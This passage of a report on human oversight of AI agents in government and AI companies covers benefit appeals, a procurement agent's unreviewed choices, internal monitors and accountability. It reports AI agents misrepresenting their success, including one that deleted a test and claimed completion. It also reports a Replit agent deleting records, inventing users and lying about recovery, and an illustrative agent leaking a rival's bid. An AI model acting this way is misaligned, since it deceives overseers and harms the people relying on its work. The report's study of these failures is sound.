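Those experts weren't officials, and their rates may not apply to benefit claims. But a low rate is a concern for anyone who plans staffing around an assumed one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on American food benefits, assumes that human review corrects 80% of the real errors that reviewers examine. If the actual rate were 44%, review would correct just over half as many errors for the same staff time.

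Planted cases have to be realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The office must remove them before anyone receives a letter, and it must check that each planted error really is an error. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores, some because the experts had no clear consensus about the right answer. Even a well-made test measures only the kinds of error its designer thought of, so the office still needs to audit real cases.

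### Audit and appeal

An auditor should pick real cases at random, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the model and ones the routing rule never sent to anybody. She should read the cook's file and reach her own view before she looks at Patel's. Otherwise she is likely to check only whether the form is complete.

Auditors can fall into the habits they are supposed to detect. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people who used AI agents to help them audit generative AI systems frequently accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change in the later stages. An office that lets a model audit its reviewers will need to test the auditors with planted errors, as well as the reviewers.

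If Patel had stopped the payment, the cook could have appealed. Caputo suggests that AI could explain a refusal to the claimant in plain language and tell her the deadline and what further evidence might help. He warns that the explanation must give the real reasons, not a later justification meant to discourage her. Patel's record makes it possible to check whether it does. A different official should hear the appeal and read the cook's evidence before Patel's reasons.

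Appeals can't replace audits if as few people appeal as the nH Predict lawsuit alleges. But a single successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects many other people. Suppose version 3.2 treated any large one-off deposit as wages. Caputo points out that cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could overwhelm the agency and leave people unaffected by the fault without a settled decision, though it may be necessary if the system has systematically refused eligible claimants. With records like Patel's, the office could search for stopped payments where version 3.2 had flagged a one-off deposit and reopen those cases first.

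## When AI agents take many steps between reviews

The reviewer of the school cook's claim had one score to interpret, but an official who uses an AI agent usually has to interpret a whole series of actions. An agent asked to buy equipment or settle a claim chooses where to look, decides which facts matter, sends messages and fills in forms, and each step affects the next. The official usually has to interpret these steps after the agent has taken them, from a log or from the agent's own summary.

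### Sixty beds and eight judgements

Suppose a council's procurement officer asks an agent to find the best-value supplier of 60 adjustable beds for care homes, get three quotes and prepare an order, on a budget of £90,000. Forty minutes later she has an order ready to sign and a one-page summary recommending a firm called Northway at £1,310 a bed, or £78,600 in total. The agent made at least eight judgements along the way, and nobody reviewed them.

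| Step | What the agent did | The unreviewed judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Searched only for electric beds | Hand-cranked beds don't count as adjustable |
| Finding suppliers | Took the first 20 search results | Firms that rank well online represent the market |
| Narrowing the list | Dropped nine firms with no prices online | They aren't worth a phone call |
| Checking the rest | Dropped the council's current supplier after finding a report of insolvency | The report concerns this firm, not one with a similar name |
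| Asking for quotes | Told two firms the lowest price so far | The council is happy to reveal one bid to another bidder |
| Reading the quotes | Took Northway's price to include installation | It does |
| Comparing them | Gave price 80% of the weight and warranty 20% | Delivery and repairs don't matter |
| Writing the summary | Mentioned only the three final bidders | The officer doesn't need to know about the others |

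The officer could catch the installation mistake by ringing Northway. At £200 a bed, installation would take the total to £90,600, which is over budget. She is less likely to notice that the current supplier is missing. Even if she refuses to sign the order, two firms still know a rival's price, because the agent sent those emails before she saw anything.

Small doubts multiply across an agent's steps, as they did in the Iraq estimate. If an agent makes eight independent judgements, each 97% likely to be sound, the chance that all eight are sound is only about 78%. A council that tested the agent one step at a time would probably be impressed, even though more than one purchase in five would involve at least one unsound judgement.

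An AI agent handling benefits claims could do more harm in fewer steps. It might flag a deposit, write to the claimant and close the claim after fourteen days without a reply. Before the claim was closed, somebody should have asked whether she hadn't replied because she had no answer or because she was in hospital.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This division is harder to apply to the beds, because a councillor might well consider weighting price at 80% a matter of policy, even though it looks like a detail of method.

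### Reading the log or trusting the summary

The officer could read the full log, but 400 entries at 20 seconds each would take her two hours and 13 minutes, which may be longer than buying the beds herself. A full log may not even exist. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The paper argues that keeping and processing every step would be impractically expensive, and that the data sits with several companies that don't share it.

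Reading the agent's summary is quicker for a purchasing officer, but the summary comes from the agent whose work she is checking. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent couldn't convert a test (a small program that checks whether other software works), so it deleted the test and reported that the conversion was complete. Nobody has established whether the same rate holds for purchasing, but if it did, an officer who read 50 summaries a month would see about one seriously misleading one.

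Experienced software developers have had longer than most people to work around this problem. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan, checking the results and, rarely, watching the agent work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked.

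The developers relied on shortcuts when they checked results. They skimmed, assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

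Another developer approved every line of serious software because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. This is a small example of how expecting questions can change a review. But it is one person's account, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Twelve of the 17 developers and the researchers worked at Microsoft.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This seems fair for code, where good tests catch many mistakes. But the procurement officer has no test that would reveal an unfairly excluded supplier.

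### Public bodies that approve projects, not actions

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies could supervise agents with their existing structures. They reviewed research and interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal).

The officials described oversight that happens at particular events. A project team goes to the data protection or cybersecurity unit when it starts a project, uses a new kind of data or adds a feature, and the unit can veto the project. Officials don't generally treat oversight as continuing after approval. Relations between teams and the unit were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to the unit.

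An office that buys a scoring model can just about manage with this, because the model does the same kind of task each day. An agent might contact a new supplier or open another department's database at any time. Schmitz and colleagues argue that specialist units can't keep up with so many events, so the departments that use agents will have to do much of the supervising, with some central coordination. They want tools that describe an agent's actions in terms that staff in those departments use. "Dropped the current supplier because of an insolvency report" would help the procurement officer more than a list of database calls.

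However, the same interviewees said staff outside digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw extra oversight as a burden. A department could easily make its procurement officer responsible for the agent without reducing her other work. The officials were also describing existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are partly inference. The interviewees all came through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

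### Teams of agents and the safety lead

Organisations can also split a task among several agents, which creates something like the problem of many hands. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. Every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and the budget.

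Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model tested, caught on average 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than programs built by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender without filling it with misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A manager who has tested a model on its own therefore knows rather little about how a team of copies will behave.

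To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the analysis controlled for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part without taking responsibility for the safety of the whole program, a pattern called diffusion of responsibility.

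These findings call for some caution because the model marking the transcripts had access to each program's outcome, which may have affected what it marked, although it had to quote evidence. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

The remedies are the more useful result for anyone designing a process. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the agents had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, often helped. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the managing agent shared with the team. It brought the sepsis results back to about the single-agent level for all the models, though one model improved only partly on the news task.

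An agent acting as safety lead is still not an accountable person. It has the role because somebody wrote a few sentences into its instructions, and the role ends with the task. Like a model that advises a commander, it has no stake in being right. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate in that field as being about whether the official, the agency or the vendor should answer for an AI system. Whoever decided how to organise the team and accepted the result should answer for the sepsis program. If the organisation chart lists "safety lead: agent 4", that person may wrongly assume that the position is filled.

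### Who answers for model-produced work at AI companies

AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to agents. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Code volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that goes into use without human changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the code anyone read.

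The volume of code alone suggests that close reading is difficult. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines, which would take seven and a half hours to read at ten lines a minute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that human review becomes the bottleneck once people can't keep pace with Claude. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes first. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is a real gain but leaves the rest for somebody else to find.

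Research is harder to check than code because it may have no agreed right answer. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

An Anthropic experiment illustrates what is left for the person reviewing agents' work. Agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. On the scale they used, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23%, and the agents reached 97%. The agents' method then failed to transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Someone at Anthropic had to work out that scoring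 97% on this test did not mean the problem was solved, and responsibility for that interpretation could not be left to the agents.

Supervision of individual actions is mostly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagging rate at one or two per thousand, which implies that people see about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. Engineers presumably read many others in their own work, but one employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what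 I've been up to anymore."

These 50 readings a week can be careful, but somebody also has to answer for the rules that select them, much as the benefits office needs an owner for its routing rule. The published figures don't identify who is responsible for the selection rules.

During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action. In November 2026 it also described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviewing a model before staff use it is sensible because internal use already gives it access to real systems.

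At OpenAI, a board committee can act on such a review. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee seems to be a forum in Bovens's sense, at least for release decisions. It would be poorly suited to asking why an engineer accepted an agent's account of a single experiment. The engineer should answer for relying on that account, and her manager should answer for whether she had time to check it.

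Outsiders have only partial access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to rely solely on Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's evaluators saw much more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so public readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

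### Approving steps, setting thresholds or delegating

The council could require its officer to approve every step. This would have stopped the emails about prices if she had still been paying attention when they came up for approval. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise a task, agents choose individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record could show 47 approved steps without showing what they would lead to. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic also opposes mandatory approval of every action because it adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it would prefer less friction, but the reviewer experiments also support its position.

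Requiring approval at thresholds uses the officer's time better. The agent would stop for approval before it spent money, excluded a bidder or disclosed a price. The thresholds are hard to choose. A spending limit of £5,000 per order doesn't stop an agent from placing sixteen orders of £4,900, so the limit has to apply to the total. A threshold based only on money would also miss the decision to drop the current supplier, which cost nothing and may have settled the result.

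The council could instead let the agent work alone within written limits, under a named owner. The delegation might read:

> The purchasing agent may find suppliers, request quotes and draft orders worth up to £90,000 in total. It has no login for the ordering or payment systems. It lists every supplier it drops, with the reason and the original evidence. It may not show one supplier's bid to another. It uses the council's published weights for price, delivery and repairs. D. Osei, head of procurement, owns this delegation, reads five complete logs chosen at random each month, and can switch the agent off. She answers to the audit committee. The delegation ends on 31 March.

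Withholding a login from an agent matters more than most of the wording in its instructions, because the agent can ignore an instruction but can't use a password it doesn't have. Huang describes an entrepreneur who wrote his limits in capital letters for a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives, invented 4,000 users and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

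Reading five logs would take Osei about eleven hours a month at the earlier reading speed. If 22% of purchases contained a flaw, she would have about a 71% chance of drawing at least one flawed purchase each month, though she might not recognise it. Planted errors would help measure how often she misses a flaw. She can fairly answer for the limits, the sampling and the decision to keep using the agent. She can't explain why it dropped a particular supplier unless somebody reads that log, so an official needs to read it if the supplier complains.

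The United Arab Emirates plans to delegate on a far larger scale. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. The government says agents will speed up decisions, improve services and increase efficiency, and that people will still come first. It has promised to train every federal employee in AI, and has named Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed to oversee the work and the minister Mohammad Al Gergawi to lead the task force.

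Speed deserves some weight, because delay also does harm. A shopkeeper who waits two weeks for a routine licence renewal loses two weeks' trade, and if an agent renews it wrongly, an official can usually correct the mistake. Delegation within limits suits work like this, but it is much less suitable for decisions on residence permits, because a refused applicant may have to leave the country before anyone reads the log.

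The plan names people at the top, but their position is roughly that of a bank's senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers half a government. Each service would still need its own owner, limits and an official who can reopen a case. The government also intends to judge departments partly by how quickly they adopt agents, so an owner who paused a faulty agent would make her department look slow, much as naviHealth's case managers missed their target by giving a patient more time.

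The owner of an Emirati AI agent would also need someone independent to answer to. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, can question ministers, but its role is largely advisory. So she would answer mainly to her superiors, who are themselves working to the two-year deadline.
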